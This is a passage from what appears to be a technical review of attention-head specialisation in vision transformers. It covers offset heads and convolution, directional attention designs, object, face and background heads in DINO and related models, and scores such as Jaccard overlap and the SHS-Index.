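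Each head then copies one pixel and multiplies it by its own matrix $W_h = W_O W_V$. Adding up the heads gives

$$\sum_{h=1}^{K^2} W_h\, x_{q+\Delta_h}$$

where $q$ is the query's position. A convolution computes the same sum, with one kernel weight for each offset, so setting each $W_h$ to the matching kernel weight makes the two layers identical.

A 3×3 kernel corresponds to nine heads, one for the query pixel, four for its direct neighbours and four for its diagonal neighbours. For example, a kernel can detect vertical edges by subtracting the left column from the right column. In this example, the query pixel lies in a small picture whose left and middle columns have brightness 1 and whose right column has brightness 5.

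| Heads | Brightness each one reads | Kernel weight | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-left, left, down-left | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Up, self, down | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Up-right, right, down-right | 5 | +1 | +15 |

The layer's output is 12. Mirroring the picture, so that the bright column is on the left, changes the output to −12. A single head that averages the nine pixels gets 21/9, or about 2.3, for both pictures.

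Cordonnier and colleagues also showed that the heads don't have to attend to single pixels, as long as some weighted combination of their attention maps isolates each pixel of the kernel. For example, one head might attend only to the query pixel while another splits its weight equally between the query and its left neighbour. Twice the second map minus the first puts all the weight on the left neighbour, so the layer can read that pixel separately even though neither head attends only to it.

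If every head gives the left and right neighbours equal weight, every combination of the heads does too, and the layer can't compute the edge detector however many heads it has. This supports a weaker version of Walmer's argument. A single layer whose attention depends only on relative position needs some asymmetry to distinguish left from right, but heads that don't fit the offset pattern can provide it. Real vision transformers are less constrained because their attention depends on content and they have many layers.

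### From pixels to patches

The proof treats each pixel as a token, while a vision transformer uses patches. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to patches and shows that the number of heads needed usually doesn't depend on the kernel size. With 16-pixel patches, a 3×3 or 5×5 kernel centred anywhere in a patch covers pixels only in that patch and the eight around it. Nine heads can fetch these nine patches, and a linear map can then apply the kernel to their pixels. The paper proves that eight heads aren't enough. A 5×5 convolution on pixel tokens takes 25 heads.

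ViT-B/16 has enough heads for this construction, with 12 per layer, but it doesn't meet the other conditions. The proof requires each head to carry a complete patch vector. In ViT-B/16 the patch vector has 768 numbers and each head works with 64, so an offset head can pass on only part of what its neighbour contains. The proof also requires a term in the attention score that depends only on relative position, but the original vision transformer adds its position embeddings to the patch content, which mixes the two in the same vector. The offset heads that Walmer and colleagues found may approximate the construction, but the theorem doesn't imply that they should appear.

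Cordonnier and colleagues tested what models with relative position encoding learn. They trained six-layer models with nine heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared them with ResNet18, a small ResNet. Each token was a block of 2×2 pixels.

In the first model, each head had a movable target offset, and attention did not depend on image content. The offsets started at random, and during training those in the fourth layer formed a grid around the query. Heads in the first two layers attended close to the query, while deeper layers also attended further away. The model reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as ResNet18.

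The second model learned its position encoding during training. Some heads in the first layers still learned to attend to single pixels, while others formed wide, left–right symmetric patterns. The model's accuracy was 91.8%. The third model could also use image content, and its accuracy was 87.1%. The researchers thought its larger number of parameters made it harder to train. Some heads in its second and third layers attended to a fixed offset from the query, and the pattern moved with the query. Walmer and colleagues thought they were the first to draw attention to offset heads, but the third model's fixed-offset heads are closely related. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) also noted that some heads in trained language transformers shift the sequence by a fixed step.

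Cordonnier and colleagues also trained a version of the first model in which each head could stretch its area of attention in any direction. Some heads ended up attending to a thin stripe of pixels or evenly to the whole image. Removing these heads, 15 of 54 in all, including six of the nine in the fifth layer, left five of the six layers with too few heads to express a 3×3 convolution. Accuracy dropped slightly but recovered after a few more epochs of training, so the model didn't need a complete set of nine offsets in every layer. It may still have needed the remaining heads, many of which could have been offset heads.

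### Sorting heads by pattern

Walmer and colleagues identified their four forms by eye. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, used a more automatic method and found much the same local heads. They collected the attention matrices of all 144 heads for 1,000 ImageNet images and kept the 196×196 part for attention between patches. They set the largest 1% of the weights to 1 and the rest to 0, then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, on the results. Heads with similar compressed descriptions ended up close together on a two-dimensional map.

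From this map they described 13 patterns, which combine four basic ones. The names refer to how the attention matrix looks when the patches are numbered row by row:

| Basic pattern | What the patches do | Depends on image content? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Attend to themselves or to a patch at a fixed offset | Usually not |
| Horizontal | Attend to several patches in their own row | Usually not |
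| Vertical | Many patches attend to the same few patches | Yes |
| Block | Patches in one region attend to one another | Yes |

The main diagonal of the matrix is self-attention. Attention to the left or right neighbour lies one cell off the diagonal, and to the patch above or below, 14 cells off. The diagonal pattern therefore includes the strict and offset heads of Walmer and colleagues, and the horizontal pattern resembles axial attention along a row.

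Heads are classified as content-independent or content-dependent by how their points group. If a head's attention pattern is the same in every image, its 1,000 points form a separate cluster. The points of heads whose patterns change with the image are scattered through one large, mixed cloud. The content-independent heads were mostly in the lower layers, and the content-dependent heads mostly in the higher layers. The method measures how stable a pattern is across images. This is good evidence about whether content matters, but it doesn't show how the query–key match produces the pattern.

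The second and third layers each had four offset heads, one per direction (right, below, left and above). Li, Wang and colleagues set the attention matrix of the second layer's "above" head to zero. The layer's output changed a lot, but the model's final predictions barely changed. They attribute this to the third layer's "above" head, which can do the same job. This is plausible, but they removed only one head at a time, so they didn't check whether removing both would change the predictions more. If it didn't, other parts of the model could be supplying the same information, or the predictions might not need it.

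A first-layer head that attends almost entirely to the query patch was among the most important in the model. Removing it for a photograph of a macaw dropped "macaw" out of the top five predictions. Two other heads had a weaker, less consistent version of this pattern and mattered much less. The method keeps only the positions of the largest weights, so it places such heads near each other despite their different strengths. Part of the damage may also come from setting the removed head's output to zero instead of to its mean.

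In an offset head, some patches at the edge of the grid have no patch at the usual offset. In the head that attends to the patch below, for example, the 14 patches in the bottom row attend to the class token instead. Attention moves information from the attended token to the query, so each patch in this head receives information from the patch below it, and the bottom row receives information from the class token. This is the reverse of the flow that Li, Wang and colleagues suggest, in which information moves down the image row by row and on to the class token. A simpler explanation for the bottom row's attention is that the softmax forces each patch to put its weight somewhere, and the class token is a convenient place when the usual target is missing.

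A model whose offset heads cover only four directions can still use information from more than four neighbours, because layers can pass information on. If a head in one layer copies from above and a head in the next copies from the left, the query patch receives information from its upper-left neighbour. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) measured how far such relays reach in video transformers. The study ranked all heads by mean spatial distance and kept either the more local half or the more global half. It then disturbed one patch and measured the effect on the 52 patches at the border of the same time slice. In early layers, the effect was larger with the global heads, but the local heads gradually overtook them with depth. The study shows that heads with a short reach can give a model a longer reach over several layers, though it doesn't separate offset heads from other local ones.

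### Building direction into the heads

Walmer and colleagues suggested that an attention layer with some built-in directional structure might improve vision transformers. An earlier design, *ConViT* (2021), built on the construction of Cordonnier and colleagues. ConViT typically has ten layers whose heads can start out as a convolution, followed by two ordinary layers.

*LookHere* (Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues, 2024) gives eight of the 12 heads in each layer of ViT-B/16 one fixed direction each: up, down, left, right and the four diagonals. A mask blocks every patch outside the head's field of view, which is 180, 90 or 45 degrees wide depending on the version. Inside the field of view, the method reduces the attention score by an amount that grows with distance. The other four heads can attend to the whole image, and all heads can attend to the class token. The model has no position embeddings.

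A right-facing head is less specific than an offset head. It can attend to any patch in a wedge that reaches the edge of the image, and it still selects among those patches by content.

Fuller and colleagues compared three versions of this design with seven other ways to encode position. They trained each of the ten on ImageNet for 150 epochs with eight different training recipes, then selected its best run on held-out images. They also tested the models, without further training, on images 1,024 pixels wide, which have 4,096 patches instead of 196. The table shows accuracy on the ImageNet validation set.

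| Position encoding | 224 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Learned embeddings (the original design) | 79.5% | 55.7% |
| Rotary encoding | 80.4% | 51.4% |
| Distance penalty without directions | 79.5% | 63.6% |
| LookHere, 180° | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| LookHere, 90° | 81.0% | 71.6% |
| LookHere, 45° | 81.1% | 73.2% |

At the training resolution, LookHere beat rotary encoding, the best of the seven alternatives, by less than one point. Averaged over the eight recipes, the 180° version led by 1.6 points. The gains were larger at 1,024 pixels, and also when the researchers trained only a linear layer on the frozen patch tokens to outline objects in street scenes. In that test, the three LookHere versions scored 55.0 to 55.5 for overlap with the correct outlines, and the best alternative scored 48.4. The advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model for the same task.

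The fairest test of direction compares LookHere with the distance penalty alone, which Fuller and colleagues describe as equivalent to LookHere without the directional masks. The 45° version beat this baseline by 1.5 points at 224 pixels and 9.5 points at 1,024 pixels. In their ablation of the 90° version, the masks no longer block anything, and accuracy at 1,024 pixels fell from 71.6% to 40.5%. This drop overstates the value of direction, because the ablation replaces the infinite penalty outside the field of view with zero but keeps the distance penalty inside it, which biases each directed head away from its assigned direction.

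The gain may not come from direction alone. The masks also force the heads to differ from one another, and Fuller and colleagues confirmed that LookHere's attention maps are more diverse. Masks that divided the image among the heads in some other way might have a similar effect, but the paper doesn't test any. Fuller and colleagues tried many arrangements of directions and found the design robust to the choice, which holds well at 224 pixels. At 1,024 pixels, however, giving the four free heads a 180° field of view lowered the 180° version from 69.2% to 54.1%. All of these results come from ViT-B/16, so they don't show whether larger models, which can learn more heads of their own, gain as much.

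Fuller and colleagues also show heads that attend to the area above the query in two models without built-in directions, one with learned relative positions and one with only a distance penalty. The second head is surprising because a distance penalty treats up and down alike, so the direction must have come from something else, perhaps the image content or the edges of the grid. The two heads are good evidence that directional attention is useful, since training produced them even though the position encoding didn't supply a direction. But at higher resolutions both also attended to other parts of the image, so a head with the offset pattern at the training resolution may lose it on a larger grid. The LookHere head kept its direction at all four resolutions in the comparison.

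## Heads that attend to objects, parts and background

An offset head attends to the same relative position whatever the picture shows. Other heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, attend to different places depending on where the objects are. Researchers find these heads by comparing attention maps with references from outside the model, such as hand-drawn outlines or recordings of where people looked.

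### From an attention map to an object mask

The best-known examples come from DINO. Caron and colleagues plotted the class token's attention in the last layer of a trained ViT-S/8, which has six heads per layer and 8-pixel patches. Their 480×480-pixel images gave 3,600 patches, enough for the maps to show outlines. Different heads attended to different objects or regions, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes, although the model was trained without labels.

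A head's score is the Jaccard similarity, or intersection over union, between the mask that holds 60% of the class token's attention weight and the object's true outline. This is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the mask has 40 patches, the object has 50 and they share 30, the score is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.50.

The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, on the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects.

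| Weights | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

An untrained model scores 22 because any mask of that size overlaps part of the object. If an object fills a quarter of a picture, a mask covering a random 60% of the picture shares 15% of the picture with the object and scores 0.15/(0.60 + 0.25 − 0.15), or 0.21. So the last layer of the supervised ViT-S/8 is barely better than chance at outlining objects, while DINO's scores about twice as high. A score of 46 is still a rough outline, which isn't surprising because DINO's training doesn't reward good masks.

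The object maps don't depend on details of DINO. In an appendix, Caron and colleagues report scores of 46.3 for MoCo-v2 (an earlier version of MoCo), 46.8 for SwAV and 47.8 for BYOL, all of which also learn by comparing views of an image without labels. DINO without its small crops scored 45.1. The appendix gives the threshold as 80% and the main text as 60%, but both report the same scores for the random, supervised and DINO models, so one of the thresholds is probably a mistake.

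### Object overlap by layer and training method

Caron and colleagues scored only the last layer, while Walmer and colleagues applied the 60% rule to every layer of their six ViT-B/16 models and reported the best head in each. They used 5,294 images from PartImageNet, which has outlines for animals, vehicles and other objects, and got very similar results on 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

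In all six models, the best head's overlap levelled off around layers 3–6, so the models can separate an object from its background well before the final layers. The average attention distance also dips in these layers. Both can happen because attention distance excludes the class token, so patches can attend to their neighbours while the class token attends to a whole object.

After the plateau, overlap fell clearly around the middle of the network in the supervised and CLIP models but stayed at comparable levels in DINO, MoCo, MAE and BEiT. MAE and BEiT set no training objective for the class token, so their results show that a model can develop object maps there without one.

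The fall coincides with a change in the attention maps. In the later layers of the supervised and CLIP models, the class token and the patches attend to a few scattered patches, which differ between images but are the same across many heads and layers. Walmer and colleagues suggest that by these layers the models have finished parsing the scene and are computing their output. The scattered patches may instead be high-norm tokens, whose unusually large vectors attract attention and distort the maps. In that case, the maps would be poor evidence of what the layers compute.

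The overlap also depends on which tokens are the queries. When Walmer and colleagues averaged the patch tokens' maps instead of using the class token's, the scores were mostly comparable, but CLIP's rose sharply in the final layer. CLIP's last layer therefore contains a good object head only when the patches are the queries. The poor class-token score is the relevant one for explaining what CLIP does, because only the class token's row affects the output in that layer.

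*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* avoids the choice between rows by not using attention weights. For each head, it measures how similar the patches' queries are to one another, does the same for keys and values, and averages the three similarity maps. It then clusters all the model's heads by these maps and calls the cluster with the most last-layer heads the object cluster. On 4,000 COCO images, about 4 of the 12 last-layer heads usually fell outside this cluster, and many heads from layers 8–10 fell inside it.

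TokenCut, an existing method for finding objects without labels, located an object correctly in a larger share of images, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, when it used only the heads in the object cluster. This is good evidence that several layers contain useful object information. It is weaker evidence about where the object heads are concentrated, because the researchers chose the cluster by counting last-layer heads, which favours the last layer. Similar queries also don't show that a head attends to an object, since two sky patches with similar queries may both attend to a bird.

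### Key-point, figure and background heads

An overlap score measures only how well a head covers an object. Yamamoto and colleagues grouped the heads without predefined categories, then looked at what each group attended to.

The study trained 36 vision transformers of the Small architecture on ImageNet, 18 by supervised learning and 18 with DINO. The models had 4, 8 or 12 layers, with six copies for each combination of depth and training method. After finding that heads shortly before the end of the network most resembled human gaze, the study selected layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer DINO models and layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer ones. With six heads per layer and six copies, this gives 144 heads. A single ViT-B/16 also has 144 heads, but these come from 12 smaller models.

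They ran a 77-second video through each model frame by frame and recorded each head's class-token map. They defined the distance between two heads as one minus the cosine similarity of their maps, averaged over frames, and used a clustering algorithm to group heads that were close. They used 24 statistical indices to choose the number of groups, and three was the most common result.

| Cluster | Heads | What the class token attends to |
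|---|---|---|
| G1 | 24 | Key points, typically the main character's face |
| G2 | 92 | Whole figures, with sharp outlines |
| G3 | 28 | The background, including the edges of walls and ceilings |

The shares are 17%, 64% and 19%, but they cover only the selected layers. Encouragingly, the clusters contain heads from separately trained models, which would be unlikely if the grouping came from chance features of one training run.

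Most published claims about heads that attend to faces rest on example pictures, so the measurements for G1 are valuable. Yamamoto and colleagues defined a head's "gaze" as the peak of its blurred attention map. They computed how often the gaze fell near the eyes, the mouth or any part of the face in 571 frames with marked faces, with weight decreasing smoothly with distance. The table gives medians, and its human data come only from viewers without autism.

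| Target | G1 heads | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Mouth | 32% | 12% | 19% |
| Whole face | 92% | 65% | 66% |

The heads attended to the eyes as much as adults did but to mouths far more, and they attended outside the face much less often than people did. On 875 ImageNet validation photographs of animals, their median for faces was 85%. This is a useful check because the clusters came from video of people, and none of the animal photographs were used in training or clustering.

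G1 heads detect more than faces. Yamamoto and colleagues showed the models five artificial pop-out displays, in which one item stands out from the rest. In the first four, the odd item differed in colour, size, shape or orientation. In the fifth, it was a square that differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching. G1 heads attended to the odd item in all five. A classical saliency model, which predicts gaze from simple features such as colour and contrast, found the first four but missed the hatched square. Three neural networks trained on human gaze missed all five.

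G2 heads showed similar pop-out behaviour, and G3 heads responded to the simpler odd items while attending more to the background. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from five displays and includes no scores, but it fits the broader description of G1 heads as attending to the most distinctive point in a scene, which is often a face in photographs and films.

Yamamoto and colleagues speculate that DINO learned a face detector because faces appear in nearly half of images, and knowing whether a feature is present gives the most information, one bit, when it appears in exactly half. In 1,000 random ImageNet images, they counted 98 with a recognisable human face and 388 showing animals with recognisable heads and faces.

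This can't be the whole explanation. A feature that appears in a fifth of the images still gives 0.72 bits, so many other common features should be nearly as useful. The supervised models learned from the same images, yet their attention was less focused on faces. Training DINO on images with no faces, or far fewer, would test the idea.

### Agreement with human gaze

The video, 12 short clips with human characters, came from an eye-tracking study of 104 people, 54 adults and 50 children, half of them with autism. Yamamoto and colleagues defined the distance between two viewers as the median, over the video, of the distance between their gaze points at each moment. They then placed the viewers in a 32-dimensional space that preserves these distances as well as possible, with the typical viewer at the centre, and added the heads. A head close to the centre attends to about the same things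 at about the same time as people do.

They compared the five closest heads of each model with the 27 adults without autism. Only the 12-layer DINO group didn't differ significantly from these adults (p = 0.10). All the supervised groups differed, as did the shallower DINO models, the children and the adults with autism.

The non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups are the same, and the researchers picked five of 72 heads because they were closest to human gaze. But the supervised 12-layer models also had 72 heads, and their closest five were much further from the adults. Selection therefore can't explain the gap between the models, which is probably due to the training method.

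The G1 heads did not fully match the adults' gaze in a clip of two boys talking. Over six seconds, the adults' gaze switched between the boys four times in near unison, while the heads stayed mostly on the boy on the right, whose face was larger. The models process each frame separately, so they can't use the head and mouth movements that guide people to the speaker. The timing still agreed to some extent, with a correlation of 0.425 between the heads' and the adults' relative attention to the two boys, even though neither face changed much in size.

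The researchers then used a second dataset, in which 63 adults had watched parts of a collection of 200 film clips. DINO heads were again close to human gaze for the 120 clips with human actors, but further from it for the 40 cartoons and further still for the 40 nature films. Heads that were relatively close to human gaze on the first video tended to remain so, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 even for nature films. DINO heads as a group moved away from human gaze, however, while the classical saliency model moved closer. Some of the agreement on the first video therefore probably reflects a shared tendency to attend to faces, which produces less agreement when no people are on screen.

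Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, tested whether DINO's attention finds the informative parts of an image, which is a different ability from matching human gaze. They took the highest class-token weight across the last layer's heads at each location and revealed a small square of patches around the peak of the resulting map. They repeated this up to ten times, blocking places they had already revealed, and had the model classify the image from the visible patches alone.

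The model kept most of its full-image accuracy. Squares selected using DINO's maps were also more useful than those selected using saliency models built to predict human gaze. DINO's class token therefore attends to places that carry information about what the picture shows. Because Dallain and colleagues merge the heads into a single map, the experiment doesn't show whether the useful squares came from the face, figure or background heads.

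### A score for object and background heads

The three clusters came from one training method and two pairs of layers. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a score that works for any head and uses it to compare model designs. The SHS-Index, named after "semantic head specialization", is the score's average over a model.

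The score uses received attention, with $r_h(j)$ for the total weight that token $j$ collects in head $h$. COCO provides outlines of the objects in each image, and every patch counts as foreground or background depending on which covers more of it. The next step imagines drawing one foreground patch $j^+$ and one background patch $j^-$ at random and asking which receives more attention:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_h = \Pr\big(r_h(j^+) > r_h(j^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(r_h(j^+) = r_h(j^-)\big)$$

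AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. It is 1 if every foreground patch receives more attention than every background patch, 0 if the reverse holds, and 0.5 if the head does not separate them. A background head is as specialised as an object head, so the score treats both directions alike:

$$\mathrm{SHS}_h = \max(\mathrm{AUROC}_h,\ 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_h)$$

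Suppose an image has five patches, two on a dog and three on grass. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs to compare.

| Head | Attention received by dog patches | Attention received by grass patches | Pairs where the dog patch gets more | AUROC | SHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.6, 1.3, 0.7 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

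Head A is an object head, head B is a background head and head C is neither. The AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers. If the value of 1.0 for the grass patch in head A were ten times higher, the patch would rank above one more object patch and the AUROC would fall to 0.67. In a real image with 150 background patches, one such sink could change the AUROC by less than 0.01, so the score is much more robust to sinks than a mask that keeps 60% of the weight.

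He and colleagues trained two 32-layer image encoders under the same conditions. One used ordinary attention throughout. The other saved computation by using windowed attention in 28 layers, where patches are split into separate groups and each patch attends only within its own group. The SHS-Index was 0.606 for the full-attention model and 0.577 for the windowed one. In the full-attention model's maps, some heads were bright on a dog and its ball and others on the background. The windowed model's heads looked alike and showed a grid along the window edges.

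Both averages are close to 0.5. An index of 0.606 means that, given a random object patch and a random background patch, the typical head ranks the one from its preferred side higher about six times in ten. The average also doesn't show how specialisation is spread across heads. A model in which every head scores 0.60 has about the same index as one in which a tenth of the heads score 1.0 and the rest 0.56, but only the second has clear object and background heads.

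The index doesn't require a head to keep the same role across images. He and colleagues take the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC for each image, then average. A head with an AUROC of 0.6 on half the images and 0.4 on the other half therefore scores 0.6, the same as a head that always slightly favours objects. A head with random attention would also score a little above 0.5, because chance deviations in either direction raise the score. However, they report that heads kept the same preference across all the images they analysed, so role-switching is unlikely to explain their results.

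The windowed model scores lower partly because of arithmetic. Each row of attention weights sums to one and patches attend only within their own window, so the attention received per patch averages exactly 1 in every window. A window full of sky therefore gets the same average as a window filled by the dog, whereas a head with full attention can shift attention from one to the other. The gap between 0.577 and 0.606 shows that windowed heads separate objects from background less well by this measure, but not that the windowed model encodes less information about which patches belong to objects.

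Changing the windows gave results consistent with this. The index rose from 0.577 to 0.588 when He and colleagues let the windows overlap, and reached 0.600 when they ordered the patches row by row so that each window covered a coherent neighbourhood. Adding a learned sink that absorbs unneeded attention raised the index in three designs, including the full-attention one (0.611), but lowered it slightly, to 0.598, in the row-by-row design.

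They also computed the index for 16 published image encoders. The 11 with full attention averaged about 0.631 and the five with windows averaged 0.585, with no overlap between the groups. The arithmetic of windows makes this clean separation less surprising. One encoder, from Qwen2.5-VL, is paired with language models of very different sizes, and its index changed by less than 0.002 between them. This is good evidence that the index reflects the design of the image encoder.

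Among He and colleagues' own designs, a higher index went with a higher average score on 22 benchmarks of image and video understanding (r = 0.858, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.98, p = 0.006). The p-value corresponds to only eight designs, and they describe the relationship as a pattern across architectures, not as causal. The designs that let patches exchange information more widely could have both better benchmark results and more specialised heads, even if the specialisation doesn't improve the results.

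### Heads that specialise by region

The scores so far are based on the content a head attends to. A head could also specialise in a region of the image, such as the lower left, whatever that region contains. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) produced such heads in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* by changing the training objective of DINOv2, an improved version of DINO released in 2023.

They first averaged the class-token maps of an ordinary DINOv2 model, a ViT-L/16 with 16 heads in its last layer, over the ImageNet validation images. Most heads concentrated on the centre. They then added two losses, both of which use a random box in each training image.

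For the inside-focus loss, the teacher network receives only an enlarged crop of the box, while the student receives the whole image. In the student's last layer, the method keeps the five heads whose attention falls most heavily inside the box, sets the other 11 to zero and multiplies the kept ones by 16/5 to compensate. The student must then match the teacher's output using only those heads. This trains heads to carry information about the region they attend to.

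In the outside-focus loss, the teacher instead sees the image with the box masked out, and the student keeps the five heads that attend most to the area outside the box. This loss is meant to make some heads attend to something other than the most obvious object. Neither loss needs labels or outlines.

The inside-focus loss spread the heads' average maps over different parts of the picture, and the outside-focus loss produced some heads that avoid the centre. A model trained with both losses had heads of both kinds. In a picture of doughnuts in front of a box, every head of the ordinary model attended at least partly to the box. In the model with both losses, four heads attended mainly to individual doughnuts, and another attended to the box and avoided the doughnuts.

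Entropy measurements support the pictures. On a scale where uniform attention has an entropy of 1, the average entropy of a single head fell from 0.884 to 0.749, while the entropy of the 16 heads' combined map hardly changed, from 0.927 to 0.917. Individual heads became more concentrated on average, but together they still covered the image.

Those two numbers would also fit heads that follow different objects wherever they appear in the picture. The average maps are the evidence for region specialisation, because a head whose average over thousands of varied photographs lies away from the centre must favour that place. Nozawa and colleagues add that the heads keep their specialisation by content, but they support this with example images, not a score for each head. Heads could plausibly specialise by both region and content, and neither the SHS-Index nor an object mask would separate the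 two.

In the table, overlap is the average for foreground and background after thresholding the mean of all 16 heads' maps, so it isn't comparable with the Jaccard scores for DINO. The last column shows accuracy when the model labels an image by its nearest neighbours among the training images.

| Training | Overlap, ImageNet-Segmentation | Overlap, PASCAL VOC | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
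| DINOv2 | 63.7% | 58.1% | 81.7% |
| Inside-focus loss added | 63.9% | 57.8% | 79.1% |
| Outside-focus loss added | 63.7% | 58.2% | 79.7% |
| Both added | 67.3% | 60.7% | 80.3% |

These models have registers, extra tokens that keep high-norm tokens out of the attention maps. Adding only one loss to these models had almost no effect on overlap. The inside-focus loss improved segmentation near the edges of the image but worsened it in the centre, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In models without registers, each loss alone improved overlap considerably.

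Classification accuracy probably drops because heads that concentrate near the centre suit ImageNet, whose photographs usually have one main object there. The method also nearly doubles the training time for the ViT-L/16, and nobody can predict which region a given head will focus on.

### Centred photographs and the choice of the best head

Centred photographs are also a problem for the other studies, because a head that always attends to the middle can be mistaken for an object head. For example, a fixed mask of the central 10×10 patches does not depend on the image, but it has an overlap of 0.64 with an object that fills the central 8×8. The SHS-Index has the same weakness, and a head that favours the corners would also score as a background specialist.

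Walmer and colleagues found that the averaged class-token maps of DINO and MoCo are blobs in the centre. They attribute this to heads that follow objects, which are centred in the photographs. The averages would look the same if the heads simply preferred the centre. Some such preference is suggested by a result from Nozawa and colleagues, who suspect that their ordinary model attended to the box behind the doughnuts because part of the box was visible in the middle of the image.

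There is also evidence against a pure centre preference. Walmer's results were much the same on COCO, whose scenes are less tidily composed than ImageNet's. In the clip of the two boys, the G1 heads attended to the boy farther from the centre. They also found the odd item in the artificial displays. Image content therefore very likely affects where the heads attend, but the size of this effect is unknown because none of these studies compares its heads with a fixed central mask or moves the objects away from the centre.

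Choosing the best head after seeing the scores also inflates the results. If head A has an overlap of 0.6 on one image and 0.2 on another, and head B has the reverse, each averages 0.4. Picking the better head for each image gives an average of 0.6, which no single head achieves. Choosing one head for the whole dataset is safer, but the best of 12 heads still scores highest partly by chance. Choosing the head on one set of images and reporting its score on another avoids this bias.

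The gap between training methods remains even without selecting the best heads. Nozawa and colleagues averaged all the last-layer heads of published Large models and found overlaps on ImageNet-Segmentation of 38.2% for a supervised model, 47.1% for CLIP and 53.7% for DINOv2 with registers. The ranking of the training methods is more reliable than the exact scores of individual "best" heads.

"Object head" also refers to different tokens in different studies. Caron et al., Yamamoto et al. and Nozawa et al. use the class token's row of the attention matrix, while He et al. use the columns, so they could label the same head differently. Walmer's comparison of rows and columns doesn't show how often this happens, because the best head in a layer may differ between the two measures.

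### Parts other than faces

There is much less evidence for heads that specialise in parts than for heads that specialise in objects or faces. Caron and colleagues showed pictures in which heads attend to different parts, but they didn't measure this. Walmer and colleagues used PartImageNet to test whether heads separate objects from their background, but didn't test whether any head attends to parts such as legs or wheels.

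They did use its part outlines in another test, which averaged the token vectors within each part and checked whether parts of the same kind clustered together. The parts did cluster by kind, and the clusters were purest around layers 9–11. The supervised model did best, followed closely by DINO and MoCo, which both beat CLIP. This shows that the patch tokens contain information about parts, but not which heads add it or whether any head attends to one kind of part.

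Yamamoto's face measurements are the exception, but faces are probably the easiest part to find because they are common in the training images and look distinctive. Text labels for what CLIP heads write can also link heads to parts, but they don't show where a head attends. An attention-based test could compute an AUROC for each head and each part of an object, counting only the patches on the object so that a general object head doesn't score well. The animal photographs that Yamamoto and colleagues used come from a collection that marks feet as well as eyes, so testing for feet heads would need little new annotation.

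## Classifying heads by position and content in the query–key match

An attention map can't show whether a head matched on position or on content, because the query–key match combines both into a single number for each pair of tokens.

Li, Wang and colleagues found their content-independent heads by checking whether a head's attention map stays the same across pictures. This only partly solves the problem. If a head makes every bird patch attend to the left side of the picture, its map changes with the picture even though it selects its targets by position.

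Suppose each token is the sum of a position part $p$ and a content part $c$, and write $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the head's query–key matrix. Before scaling, the score for query token $i$ and key token $j$ is

$$(p_i + c_i)^\top M\,(p_j + c_j) = p_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M c_j + c_i^\top M p_j + c_i^\top M c_j$$

Each term pairs the query token's position or content with the key token's position or content. The softmax receives only the sum of the terms.

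### Three heads with the same attention map

A toy picture has four patches in a 2×2 grid, and each token has two numbers. The first is its position, −1 in the left column and +1 in the right. The second is its content, +1 for bird and −1 for sky. A query–key matrix then has four entries, with rows for the query's two numbers and columns for the key's. These three matrices each use one pairing:

$$M_{PP}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_{CC}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_{CP}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

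The position–position head $M_{PP}$ multiplies the query's position by the key's position, so patches attend to their own column. The content–content head $M_{CC}$ multiplies the query's content by the key's content, so bird patches attend to bird patches and sky patches to sky patches. The content–position head $M_{CP}$ multiplies the query's content by the key's position and negates the product. Bird patches then attend to the left column and sky patches to the right column, regardless of what those columns show.

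In the first picture, the left column shows birds and the right column shows sky. For the bottom-left patch, all three heads score the left column +1 and the right column −1. After a softmax without the usual scaling, each left patch gets a weight of 0.44 and each right patch 0.06. The heads' scores also match for the other three queries, so their attention matrices are identical.

In the second picture, the two bottom patches have swapped places, and the bottom-left patch now shows sky.

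| Head | Patches that get 0.44 each, first picture | Patches that get 0.44 each, second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Position–position | Left column | Left column |
| Content–content | Left column | The two sky patches |
| Content–position | Left column | Right column |

Real heads are harder to separate, because their tokens have hundreds of numbers and one head can use several pairings at once.

### Channels in the query–key matrix

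Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, take $M$ apart with the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$x_i^\top M x_j = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\,(x_i\cdot u_n)\,(v_n\cdot x_j)$$

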